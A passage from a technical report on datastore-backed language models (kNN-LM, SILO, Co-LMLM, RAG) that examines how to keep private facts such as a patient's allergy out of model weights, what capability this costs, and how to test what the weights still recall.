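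The LMLM had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on Wikipedia, while the RAG system used OpenAI's original GPT-2, whose training text excluded Wikipedia. In a closer comparison by Feldman and colleagues, both models had trained on the same text.

| Test | Standard model with RAG | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 15.3 | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| PopQA | 33.9 | 50.6 | 51.8 |
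| TriviaQA | 42.5 | 36.9 | 48.8 |
| T-REx | 86.4 | 54.5 | 86.5 |

Co-LMLM and passage retrieval each did better on two of the four tests, and combining them did best on all four. Co-LMLM was better at questions about obscure subjects, perhaps because each lookup targets one fact, while a retrieved passage contains many. A company that combined the methods would have to delete Berg's allergy from both the fact records and the stored passages to remove it.

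### Deciding when to look something up

An LMLM can answer wrongly even when its datastore contains the fact. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA answers from the Co-LMLM trained on web pages and found 45 errors. The search returned the wrong text in 32 of them, the model never looked up the relevant fact in 12, and it retrieved the answer but didn't use it in one.

The model retrieved text about a photography magazine, for instance, when asked who directed the film *The Photo*. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director but not its writer. Some questions were ambiguous, including one about who wrote *Rage*, which is the title of at least five books.

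Forcing a lookup before every answer raised this model's SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.6% and its TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3%. On the full PopQA set, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct answers wrong.

These mistakes make deletion harder to test. If the model fails to mention Berg's allergy, the record may be gone, or the model may not have looked it up. The company would need to show that the model could retrieve the fact before the deletion.

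### How this differs from SILO

Min and colleagues kept restricted text out of SILO's training, but the developer of an LMLM includes the text and masks the loss on the marked facts. If the company trained an LMLM on Berg's note, the model would still receive "penicillin" as input and use it to predict the rest of the note.

Without a datastore, SILO performed poorly on clinical notes, partly because it had never trained on any. An LMLM can train on such notes to learn how doctors write, while leaving many of the facts about their patients to the datastore.

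However, the mask is only a partial barrier. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* that each token in training is both a target the model learns to predict and context for predicting later tokens. Masking a token's loss removes only the first role.

To separate a token's effect as context from its effect as a prediction target, Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong ones. In one version, the model used the wrong tokens as context but never trained to predict them, and it still became worse at predicting clean text. When the wrong tokens were plausible given the text before them, they did more damage as context than as targets. The experiment shows that a token can affect what a model learns even if the model never trains to predict it, but it didn't test whether a model can recall a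 masked fact.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) describes a method that relies on this effect. The method masks the loss on risky passages but leaves them in the model's context, so the model learns to understand them by predicting the safer text that follows. A company that wanted to keep the virus protocol out of the weights would be trying to prevent this kind of learning.

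Masking is also less effective when a fact is repeated. Suppose Berg's note first records her allergy and later states, "She wears a bracelet warning of her penicillin allergy." Feldman and colleagues treat a second annotation of the same fact in a document as an error, so a correctly annotated note would leave the later "penicillin" unmasked. If the first mention is still in the model's input, the model can copy the word, and training does little to make it memorize the allergy. But Co-LMLM processes at most 4,096 tokens at a time during training. In a long medical record, the second mention could fall in a segment without the first, and training would then push the model to memorize the allergy. The same could happen if another document repeated the fact and the annotators missed it.

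An LMLM that trained on Berg's note therefore doesn't have the same weights as a retain model. Masking also doesn't help a patient or copyright owner who objects to the company training on the text at all. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge stays in the weights, and their models still answer some questions correctly with the datastore switched off.

As with RETRO, a developer could train Co-LMLM only on permissive text and add the restricted records afterward. To add a document, the developer only has to mark its facts and run the model over it once, without further training. Training on permissive text alone would keep Berg's note out of the weights, but the model would miss the chance to learn from clinical writing. It is also unclear how well such a model would search unfamiliar text, because Feldman and colleagues built the datastores for their main factual tests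 from text the models had already trained on.

### Scale, scope and upkeep

The largest model either team trained from scratch this way had 382 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Larger models memorize facts more easily, so they may learn more of them from unmarked repetitions. Testing this would take far more computing power, which Artzi said in July 2026 that the team was trying to obtain.

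Most of the factual tests also cover encyclopedic knowledge such as names, dates and places. Co-LMLM can store longer phrases than the first design, but its annotators still look for short answers to specific questions. The virus protocol is harder to divide into such answers, because an annotator might mark its temperatures and quantities but leave the order of the steps and the reasons for them in the ordinary training text.

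The developer must annotate the entire training corpus before training starts. Feldman and colleagues consider this extra work relatively modest and have released their annotations of Wikipedia and 90 billion tokens of web text. A hospital would still have to annotate its own documents. It might not be allowed to send patient notes to an outside model, and if it trained its own annotation models on those notes, their weights could retain patient information too.

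Co-LMLM's datastore, like a kNN-LM's, works only with the version of the model that created it, so the released model, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, comes with its own index. Further training changes the hidden states, and Feldman and colleagues list adapting an existing index to a fine-tuned model as an unsolved problem. Rebuilding the index means running the new model over all the annotated text again, which produced 2.2 billion records for their largest datastore.

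The first LMLM avoids this problem because it writes its requests in words and a separate model turns them into embeddings. The company could keep the existing datastore and train a new model to write the same kind of requests. With Co-LMLM, it would have to build a new index for each model and make sure Berg's deleted records weren't still in an old one.

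## Measuring the capability gap against dense models

Keeping text out of the weights lets a developer remove its facts, but a model also learns skills from its training text, and a datastore may not supply those. To find out what the system has lost, the developer has to compare it with a dense model. Published comparisons often change several things at once. DeepMind compared RETRO with models up to 37 times its size, and SILO's baseline, Pythia, was trained on a different corpus.

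### A fair comparison

Suppose the hospital's company has 100 billion tokens of text and wants to keep 20 billion of them out of training. To measure how much capability this would lose, the company could build four systems around models of the same size.

| System | Training text | Datastore |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | All 100 billion tokens | None |
| Permitted text only | 80 billion permitted tokens | None |
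| Removable system | 80 billion permitted tokens | 20 billion restricted tokens |
| Full training plus datastore | All 100 billion tokens | 20 billion restricted tokens |

Comparing the removable system with the permitted-text model shows how much the datastore contributes, and comparing it with the dense model shows how far the company falls behind an ordinary developer. The capability lost to removability itself is the gap between the removable system and a model trained on all the text that also has a datastore, because a company willing to train on the restricted text could also search it. Most large studies instead measure how much a datastore adds to a model that has probably already trained on the same text.

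The systems should also use the same amount of computing. Singh and colleagues estimate that training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and that embedding R tokens with a model of M weights takes about 2MR. With one billion weights, the dense model would need 6 × 10²⁰ operations, and training on only the permitted text would take 4.8 × 10²⁰. Embedding the restricted text with an eight-billion-weight model, the size that Singh and colleagues used, would add 3.2 × 10²⁰, so the removable system would use a third more computing than the dense one. An embedding model with 0.6 billion weights would add only 0.24 × 10²⁰, and the company could train on another 16 billion tokens before matching the dense model's total.

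Recall, reasoning and writing need separate scores, because an average could hide a serious weakness in one of them. "What is Anna Berg allergic to?" tests recall. "Can she take amoxicillin?" tests reasoning, because the model has to combine her note with the fact that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin. Drafting her discharge letter tests writing.

### Better predictions without better writing

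The kNN-LM's main published advantage is lower perplexity. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether lower perplexity leads to better writing. They gave a small GPT-2 model the first 100 tokens of Wikipedia passages and had it write the next 150, with and without a datastore. The datastore lowered the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations each, and chose the text written without the datastore 51% of the time and the text written with it 49%.

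The datastore improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens. Perplexity can still fall, because large improvements on a few tokens can outweigh small losses on many. If a datastore raises one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 and lowers nine others from 0.5 to 0.45, perplexity over those ten tokens falls by 26%.

Wang and colleagues also found that as the text grew longer, the datastore's predictions lost certainty faster than the model's own. They suggest that the search becomes less reliable when the query is the model's own writing. Their datastore contained only text the model had already trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether new facts would have improved the writing.

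### Reasoning with a kNN-LM

Geng and colleagues ran a broader test on 22 datasets with three models of seven or eight billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used the same two datastores that had lowered perplexity on matching text. One held mostly news and Wikipedia text, and the other held mathematics textbooks.

On nine classification tests, such as judging whether a review is positive, the datastores often helped. Llama 2's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0%, for example. The gains were uneven, and Llama 3 lost nine points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On reasoning tests, the datastores usually lowered scores. These are the results for Llama 2:

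| Test | No datastore | News and Wikipedia | Mathematics textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: school mathematics problems | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science questions | 41.8 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| Natural Questions: real search queries | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | 39.2 | 38.7 | 38.5 |
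| BIG-Bench Hard: varied reasoning puzzles | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 |

Most of the changes are small. Llama 2 had the largest drop on GSM8K. With the same datastore, Llama 3 fell from 45.7 to 44.3 and Mistral rose by 0.2. The results are therefore stronger evidence that kNN-LMs fail to improve reasoning than that they damage it.

A kNN-LM makes these errors because it retrieves words that followed similar text, whether or not they answer the question. Asked for Britain's largest supermarket chain, the plain model correctly answered Tesco. The kNN-LM found a news sentence in which "Asda" followed "Supermarket giant", and answered Asda. In another problem, it had to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. It retrieved numbers from passages about scheduling and passwords, and answered 10 instead of 11.

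Poor searching explains only part of this. Geng and colleagues built datastores from the test questions and their answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbors. Llama 3's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, but only from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA and from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions. The researchers also tuned λ, the weight given to the datastore, on examples from HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, and found that the best value for the news and Wikipedia datastore was close to zero.

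Their larger datastore held only 610 million tokens, and they think a much bigger one might improve reasoning but probably wouldn't. Their models had probably already trained on a lot of similar text. The experiment therefore shows the limits of adding a kNN-LM to a finished model, but doesn't measure how much capability the model would have lost without that training text.

### Reasoning with whole passages

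A model can combine a passage it reads with other knowledge more easily than it can combine a kNN-LM's next-word records. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) tested passage retrieval in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, using 1.4 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as Geng and colleagues had. They placed three retrieved passages in the prompt of the version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights.

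With a datastore, the smaller Llama 2 model's score rose from 64.1 to 77.0 on TriviaQA and from 26.6 to 34.6 on Natural Questions. On both tests, the model beat the 13-billion-weight version without a datastore. The gains were smaller on MMLU (45.8 to 49.3) and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (36.6 to 39.4), and the smaller model didn't catch up with the larger one on either test.

Shao and colleagues also compared systems that had used equal amounts of training compute, including the compute used to build the datastore. The systems with datastores did better, partly because embedding text takes much less compute than training on it. Their embedding model had 177 million weights, so by the formulas above, embedding a token takes less than a hundredth of the compute needed to train a seven-billion-weight model on it.

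However, the benefit depended on how well the model had been trained. Pythia models, trained on at most 300 billion tokens, followed much the same curve on trivia questions as OLMo models trained on up to two trillion. On MMLU and MedQA, the OLMo models improved, while the Pythia models stayed close to random guessing even with 12 billion weights and a datastore. A developer with a limited supply of permissive text may therefore end up with a model that can copy Berg's allergy from her note but can't work out which drugs it rules out.

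Better datastores have since produced larger gains on reasoning tests. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a datastore of 380 billion words, from heavily filtered web text plus textbooks, papers, mathematics and other sources. They tested it with two Llama models.

| Test | 8B alone | 8B with datastore | 70B alone | 70B with datastore |
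|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro: harder exam questions | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH: competition problems | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA: graduate physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA: graduate biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA: graduate chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

CompactDS raised the smaller model's mathematics score by nine points, whereas Geng and colleagues' datastores lowered Llama 2's. The two experiments differ in method, datastore and model, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered most. But the comparison shows that the poor results for kNN-LMs don't apply to every kind of datastore.

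The larger Llama model did worse on GPQA with passages than without. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 with passages on a subset of the same questions. Lyu and colleagues also selected the three of 100 retrieved passages that made the correct answer most likely. With those passages, the 8B model averaged 71.2 on three sets of exam questions, slightly above the 70B model's 70.1 without a datastore. A real search can't use the answer to choose passages, but this result shows that the datastore contained useful text that ordinary search ranked too low.

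No single source accounted for the gains. The 8B model's average score across all the tests was 48.3 alone, 49.0 with one copy of Wikipedia and 55.1 with the full datastore. In a preliminary test, removing four of the least useful sources still lowered the GPQA score by 1.8%. An operator that loses the right to use a large collection could therefore lose some reasoning performance as well as the facts.

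### How much training a datastore can replace

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, measured the benefit of retrieval in training compute. They trained five models and let each one search the collection it had trained on. They then fitted a curve to the models' MMLU scores without retrieval and used it to estimate how much more training compute each model would need to match its own score with retrieval.

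| Model weights | MMLU alone | MMLU with retrieval | Extra training needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 times |

The last column gives total compute as a multiple of what the model had used, and averages 4.9. The figure for the largest model is less certain because it is extrapolated well past any model the researchers trained. Retrieval was worth a larger multiple in science and mathematics (6.2 on average) than in the humanities (2.5), so it did more than supply obscure facts.

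Fang and colleagues found that their datasets already contained 14.1% of the test questions in MMLU and 32.0% of those in MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. When they removed the matching documents, the MMLU gains hardly changed. The MATH-500 gains shrank but remained substantial.

The results for recall were even stronger. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights went from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, when it was given retrieval and a second model to rank the retrieved text. Record quality mattered a great deal. With Wikipedia as the only source, the model scored 59.1% using a common text version from June 2025 and 69.0% using a version from the same month that kept more of the tables and information boxes. A hospital could lose facts in the same way if converting its records to text dropped form fields, where allergies often appear.

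All five of Fang and colleagues' models had trained on the text they searched, and Llama 3.1 had probably trained on most of it too. The 4.9 multiplier therefore measures the benefit of adding a datastore to a dense model. A removable system would start from a lower score because it would not have trained on the restricted text.

Singh and colleagues tested this situation directly, with smaller models. They trained models with 30 million to three billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text, and filled the datastores with other documents from the same corpus. They summarized the results on nine tests in a formula:

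$$L = P - \frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\, s^{\zeta}}$$

Here L measures how poorly the model predicts the correct answer, n is its number of weights in billions, and r is the number of tokens in the datastore, also in billions. The number of training tokens per weight, divided by ten, is s. The first term, P, describes a model without a datastore that has trained on d billion tokens:

$$P = L_0 + \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}$$

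The term with A is the error from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as n grows. The term with B is the error from limited training, and it shrinks as d grows. $L_0$ is the error that would remain however large n and d became.

Everything after the minus sign in the first formula is the datastore's benefit:

- C sets the overall size of the benefit.
- The factor with δ adjusts it for model size. If δ is positive, larger models benefit less.
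- The factor with ζ adjusts it for training tokens per weight. If ζ is positive, heavily trained models benefit less.
- The logarithm describes diminishing returns, with each doubling of the datastore adding about the same amount. The constant η controls how large a datastore must be before it starts to help.

For Natural Questions, the fitted values are C = 0.0132, δ = 0.60, ζ = 0.26 and η = 1,000,000. For a model with one billion weights and ten billion training tokens, the factors for size and training both equal one, so a datastore of one billion tokens reduces L by 0.0132 × 13.8, or about 0.18. A datastore of twenty billion tokens reduces it by 0.22. For a model three times as large, with three times the training, the smaller datastore reduces L by only 0.09.

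The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting results for combinations of model and training it hadn't been fitted to. But η reached the highest value allowed on every test, so the formula can't show how small a useful datastore could be. It also gives little information about models with many more than three billion weights.

A datastore with one token per model weight gave a median of 91% of the largest benefit, and datastores up to 20 times as big added little. These results are for average scores on general tests. But if a doctor asks about Berg, the system needs her note, however much other text the datastore holds.

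The choice of score even changed which models appeared to benefit most. Small and lightly trained models gained more on seven of the nine tests when Singh and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer, but large and heavily trained models gained more on all six multiple-choice tests when they measured accuracy. Retrieval can also raise the probability of wrong answers. For example, if it raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.04 in a small model and that of a wrong answer from 0.02 to 0.05, the correct answer becomes four times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. If retrieval moves the correct answer from 0.30 to 0.40 in a larger model and the wrong one from 0.35 to 0.30, that model now gets the question right.

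In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the share of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions and SimpleQA barely changed, so Fang and colleagues' results seem less general. Good recall seems to require a capable enough reader and a datastore that contains the answer, and Singh and colleagues used much smaller models and web-text datastores.

They also found that a datastore was a poor substitute for training until a model had trained on about five tokens per weight. Beyond that point, each token in the datastore replaced several training tokens. A developer should therefore have enough permitted text to train the model properly before relying on the datastore for the rest.

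Most of the benefit remained when the datastore held text the model had already trained on, and in heavily trained models new text had almost no advantage. Fang and colleagues' results may therefore be a reasonable guide to how much a datastore improves a model, though they don't show how well a removable system would perform before its datastore is added.

### Moving a whole subject out of the weights

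Singh and colleagues divided their web text at random, so the training text and the datastore covered the same subjects. But a hospital that withholds all its clinical notes removes a whole kind of writing from training. SILO is closer to this case, and its datastores closed most of the average perplexity gap with Pythia but little of the gap on books. Min and colleagues limited those datastores to about a billion tokens because they had limited computing resources, so larger ones might have closed more.

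The evidence supports moving facts out of the weights and into a datastore. An eight-billion-parameter model answered almost none of the SimpleQA questions on its own, but three-quarters of them with a good datastore. The LMLM experiments, which compared models trained on the same articles, also found large gains in factual recall and little or no loss of language understanding.

It is less certain that a datastore can supply skills. From thousands of clinical notes, a model might learn what doctors' abbreviations mean, which symptoms matter together and how to organize a discharge letter. A datastore could supply an example of each, but the model would still need to interpret it and apply it to another patient. In Singh and colleagues' tests, retrieval barely changed scores on GSM8K, and the search often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. The mathematics gains in the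 CompactDS experiments came from models that had already been trained extensively. Retrieved text probably supports reasoning best when the model has already learned the underlying skill from other data.

The hospital's company could therefore keep patients' records in the datastore and train the model on openly licensed medical papers and textbooks. This training would teach the model why a penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin without teaching it which patients have the allergy. It may not teach the model to read and write clinical notes, so the company would have to test that separately.

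No large model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been trained with a substantial body of knowledge kept out of its weights for a datastore to supply. Feldman and colleagues trained models with about 360 million weights, and Singh and colleagues went up to three billion. Fang and colleagues' model had 77.8 billion weights, but it was trained on the same text it searched. Nobody has run the four-way comparison at scale with an entire subject excluded either. Writing is the least studied part of that comparison, and Shao and colleagues left long-form writing to future work.

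### Speed and serving cost

A system that searches once and then answers can be much faster than a kNN-LM, which searches before every token. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports an average of 2.79 seconds per HotpotQA question: 0.13 seconds to encode the question, 0.02 to search and 2.64 to write the answer.

Searching takes a larger share of the time when the datastore is bigger or the hardware is slower. *TeleRAG* (2025) measured six retrieval systems and found that searching on CPUs took 41% of the time for single questions and 61% for batches of four. Moving the index to a GPU cut these shares to 11% and 28%, but used memory that could otherwise help serve more users. *RAGO* (Jiang, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that searching can take over 80% of the time with the largest datastores, but less than 1% when the system searches only a long document uploaded by a user. It also found that systems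 that search repeatedly while writing can stall as the model waits for results, which is a concern for RETRO and LMLMs as well as kNN-LMs.

Large datastores also need a lot of memory. Lyu and colleagues' datastore has 1.9 billion passages, and its uncompressed embeddings would take 5.4 terabytes. They compressed the index to 456 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one large server and returns results in under a second. A 125-gigabyte version lowered the average score by only one point. Shao and colleagues' datastore needs 12.4 terabytes of memory for fast searching on one machine.

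The model also has to read what the search returns. Jiang and colleagues estimate that processing L tokens with a model of M weights takes about 2ML operations. A three-billion-weight model reading 4,000 tokens of passages therefore does twice as much arithmetic as a 30-billion-weight dense model handling a question and answer totaling 200 tokens. The small model may still respond sooner, because a model can read its whole prompt at once but writes its answer one token at a time.

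These costs recur with every question. For Singh and colleagues' two largest models, searching and reading passages for a million questions would add about 2% of the training cost. At that rate, the added cost would equal the training cost after roughly 50 million questions. A popular assistant could reach that number quickly, though its operator would save money if the datastore made a smaller model sufficient.

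Letting a model explore the datastore uses far more tokens than running a single search. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared one word-matching search with an AI agent that opened and read files until it found an answer. On the smallest collection, the agent scored 77.4 and the search scored 74.7, but the agent used 226,000 tokens per question instead of 5,800. On a larger collection the agent used 343,000 tokens per question, and its accuracy fell sharply as the number of documents grew.

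## Measuring how much knowledge remains in the weights

A system can use its datastore well and still hold the same facts in its weights. Before the hospital's company tells Anna Berg that deleting her note will remove her allergy from the system, it must check whether the model can state the allergy without the note. The basic method is the no-retrieval test, which means switching off the datastore and asking the model for the fact.

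### Switching retrieval off

To test a model without its datastore, the operator sets the datastore's weight λ to zero for a kNN-LM, or leaves the retrieved passages out of the prompt for RAG. An LMLM needs more care because it generates the markers that start lookups. Feldman and colleagues lowered the score of every lookup marker by 100 before each token was selected. This made the markers practically impossible to generate, so Co-LMLM had to answer in plain text.

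When Raeesi and Roed turned retrieval off in their audit of the first LMLM, lookups returned "unknown" and the model gave the deleted answer for only 0.11% of facts. This result may understate how much knowledge remains in the weights, because the model had been trained to repeat whatever a lookup returned.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from the restricted text. Penicillin allergy is common, so a model could guess that Berg has it without knowing anything about Berg. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) measures such guessing by hiding the subject of a sentence, so the model must complete "___ was born in" without a name. For more than half of the relations tested, the predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6.

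The company could instead use the names of invented patients for comparison. Suppose the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.30 after "Anna Berg is allergic to" and an average of 0.28 after the same words with invented names. Berg's name has barely raised the probability. If the first figure were 0.60, the model would probably have learned something about her.

The model might have learned that from permitted text, however, so the company also needs to compare it with a retain model, which never saw the note. If both models give "penicillin" 0.60, the knowledge came from somewhere else. If the retain model gives 0.28, the note is the likely source.

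### Asking in more than one way

A model may fail one question about a fact but answer another correctly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight answers per question. They counted a fact as encoded in the weights if the model could usually supply it after reading the article text that preceded it, and as known only if the model could also answer four ordinary questions. Two of those four reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first concert at a certain club instead of where the band played its first concert.

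GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly. A company that asked one direct question per fact would therefore miss much of what such a model has encoded.

To test for Berg's allergy, the company should give the model the opening of her note and let it continue, then ask direct, reworded, reversed and multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues required success on all four question types because they wanted to measure usable knowledge. A test for leakage should count success in any format. It should also require fewer correct answers than their threshold of more than half, since someone who can ask repeatedly may learn a lot from an answer that appears once in eight tries.

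The company should test the model with and without reasoning, but interpret the two results differently. Calderon and colleagues excluded reasoning from their test of encoding because a model can work out an answer from other facts. For example, if a permitted document mentions that Berg's doctor prescribed a substitute for penicillin, the model might infer the allergy.

A model may still store a fact even if it fails many questions about it. On one set of questions in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama 3 with eight billion weights ranked the correct answer first 17.2% of the time, but in its top five 57.9% of the time. Some of the top-five hits would be lucky guesses, so this measure needs a guessing baseline too.

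*Inside-Out* (2025) compares what three models output with what researchers could detect from their internal signals. The internal signals revealed 40% more knowledge on average. In extreme cases, ranking answers by these signals put the correct one first, even though the model almost never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The no-retrieval test therefore gives a lower limit on how much knowledge the weights contain.

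### Co-LMLM with its datastore off

Feldman and colleagues ran the no-retrieval test on the 360-million-weight Co-LMLM they had trained on Wikipedia. The table compares its percentage scores with those of the standard model trained on the same articles.

| Test | Standard model | Co-LMLM, datastore on | Co-LMLM, datastore off |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
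| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM relies on its datastore to answer questions. Without the datastore, it answered seven of the 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, and its PopQA score fell by 33 points.

But SimpleQA and PopQA are poor measures of how well masking kept facts out of the weights, because the standard model did almost as badly on them as the masked model. A model this small doesn't memorize many obscure facts even when it trains on them normally, so there was little memorization for masking to prevent.

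T-REx, in which the model completes a factual sentence, is more informative. The standard model scored 46.3 and Co-LMLM scored 27.4 with its datastore off, so masking seems to have kept a good deal of knowledge out of the weights. The gap was similar for the models trained on web pages, where the standard model scored 50.5 and Co-LMLM scored 33.3. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in four sizes of the first LMLM, which scored 8.5 to 13.5 points below the matching standard models.

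These comparisons show how much masking reduced recall, but not how close recall came to zero. To measure that, the researchers would need a model that had never trained on the tested facts.

### Why some answers survive

Many T-REx answers can be guessed. For example, the expected answer to "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___" is "actor". A model can guess this from the sentence alone, and the scoring accepts the answer anywhere in the first five words. Running the same sentences with invented names would show how much of the score of 27.4 comes from guessing. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) recommends separating exact recall from both uncertain guesses and shortcuts of this kind, since all three can produce a correct answer.

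Some facts probably reached the weights, including those the annotators missed. Rewording the returned text during training may also leave traces in the weights, because the model has to supply the article's own words instead of copying them.

The questions used to train the search can also reveal facts. One question was what position Arun Kumar Sharma held before becoming a reader, a university post that the article mentions only later. Training pulls the model's internal state toward the question, which rewards the model for anticipating "reader". About 16 of the 790 annotations that Feldman and colleagues checked had this kind of leak.

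On FactScore, Co-LMLM without its datastore scored almost twice as high as the standard model, so this result needs a different explanation. FactScore is the share of correct claims in a biography, so a model can improve its score by making safer claims. *Core* (2024) warns that obvious or repeated claims can inflate such scores. Co-LMLM normally opens a lookup just before a name, date or number. With lookups blocked, it may write a vaguer claim, such as "was an American politician", where a standard model would invent a birthplace.

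Results from the first LMLM also suggest that the high score doesn't simply reflect memorized facts. Without a datastore, the two smallest models scored higher on FactScore than their standard counterparts (14.9 vs. 10.7 and 11.3 vs. 10.1), but the two larger ones scored lower (10.4 vs. 14.4 and 12.8 vs. 14.0). If the extra points came from memorized facts, the larger models should have had at least as big an advantage. Counting the specific claims in each biography would help settle the question.

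Blocking lookups could also hide knowledge that remains in the weights. Co-LMLM learned to open a lookup whenever it needed a fact, so it wasn't trained to write with lookups blocked. A stricter test would first fine-tune the model to answer unrelated questions without lookups, then ask about the restricted facts. This matters most if the company plans to release the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could fine-tune the model this way.

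### How restricted text reaches the weights

A company that keeps Berg's note out of training altogether avoids the problems of masking, but information about the allergy can still reach the model in several ways.

**Paraphrases in permitted text.** Rewording a passage does little to prevent memorization. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, in which near-copies contributed about 80% as much to memorization as exact copies. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that passages with the same meaning change a model's weights in more similar ways as models become more capable. Paraphrases may therefore be a bigger problem for a large commercial model than for the small LMLMs that researchers have tested.

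They are also easy to miss. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search of training corpora for items equivalent to two sets of programming problems. Such items were rare in the corpora overall, but most of the test problems had at least one. The researchers found them by examining the 100 training items most similar to each problem. The company could do the same for each restricted record, with a reviewer judging whether any of the 100 passages states the protected fact. This would give only a minimum count, since there may be more matches beyond the first 100.

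The company may want to tune its retriever on restricted text, such as real patient records, to find the right note more often. In Co-LMLM, the same network searches and writes, so this tuning changes the weights that produce answers, and the no-retrieval test can detect the result. RAG often uses a separate encoder that never writes text. The language model could pass the test even if the encoder links Berg's name with penicillin, and an outsider might be able to extract private text from such an encoder.

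The company can check a separate encoder by comparing it with a copy saved before the tuning. It would embed "Anna Berg" and several invented names with both versions, then measure how close each name lies to "penicillin allergy". If only Berg's name has moved closer, the encoder has learned the connection.

**Fine-tuning on logged answers.** Suppose doctors ask the assistant about Berg, and the company later fine-tunes the model on logs of those conversations to improve its tone. If the logs contain the answers but not the retrieved passages, the model can't copy Berg's allergy from the context, so training pushes it to memorize the allergy.

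Zhao and colleagues compared ordinary and masked fine-tuning on facts about fictional authors. The loss on those facts fell quickly with ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests the model was memorizing them, but stayed high throughout with masking. The company could mask the facts in its logs, or save the identifiers of the records behind each answer and fine-tune only on conversations that used no restricted records. Either way, it should repeat the no-retrieval test after every round of fine-tuning.

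**Distillation from a model with retrieval.** In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. If the teacher can read the datastore and the student can't, the student has to reproduce the retrieved facts from its own weights. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) does this deliberately. The teacher's prompt contains the question and its correct answer, while the student's contains only the question, so training moves the answer into the student's weights. Han and colleagues cite several other systems that pass on the benefits of retrieval this way. Their own method trains a separate memory network and leaves the main model unchanged, so an operator could at least discard that network.

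Distillation doesn't always transfer what the teacher retrieved. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) describes an agent that acts in an environment and can look up lessons from past episodes. Training a student to imitate this agent added only one percentage point over a control, while letting a student with fixed weights look up the lessons added 34 points. The paper's explanation is that weights can absorb a correction that applies in most situations, but not one that depends on the situation. Berg's allergy is a fixed answer to a simple question, so the company shouldn't rely on distillation to leave it out. It should remove restricted records from the teacher's datastore before the teacher produces any training data.

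The company can also plant test records to check whether its own use of the datastore is putting facts into the weights. It would add notes about invented patients with unusual allergies and have staff ask the assistant about them. Because no permitted text mentions these patients, a later version of the model that names their allergies with the datastore off must have learned them through tuning, logs or distillation. The company would still need the similarity search to find paraphrases of real notes in the original training text, which planted records can't detect.

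### When a passage contradicts the weights

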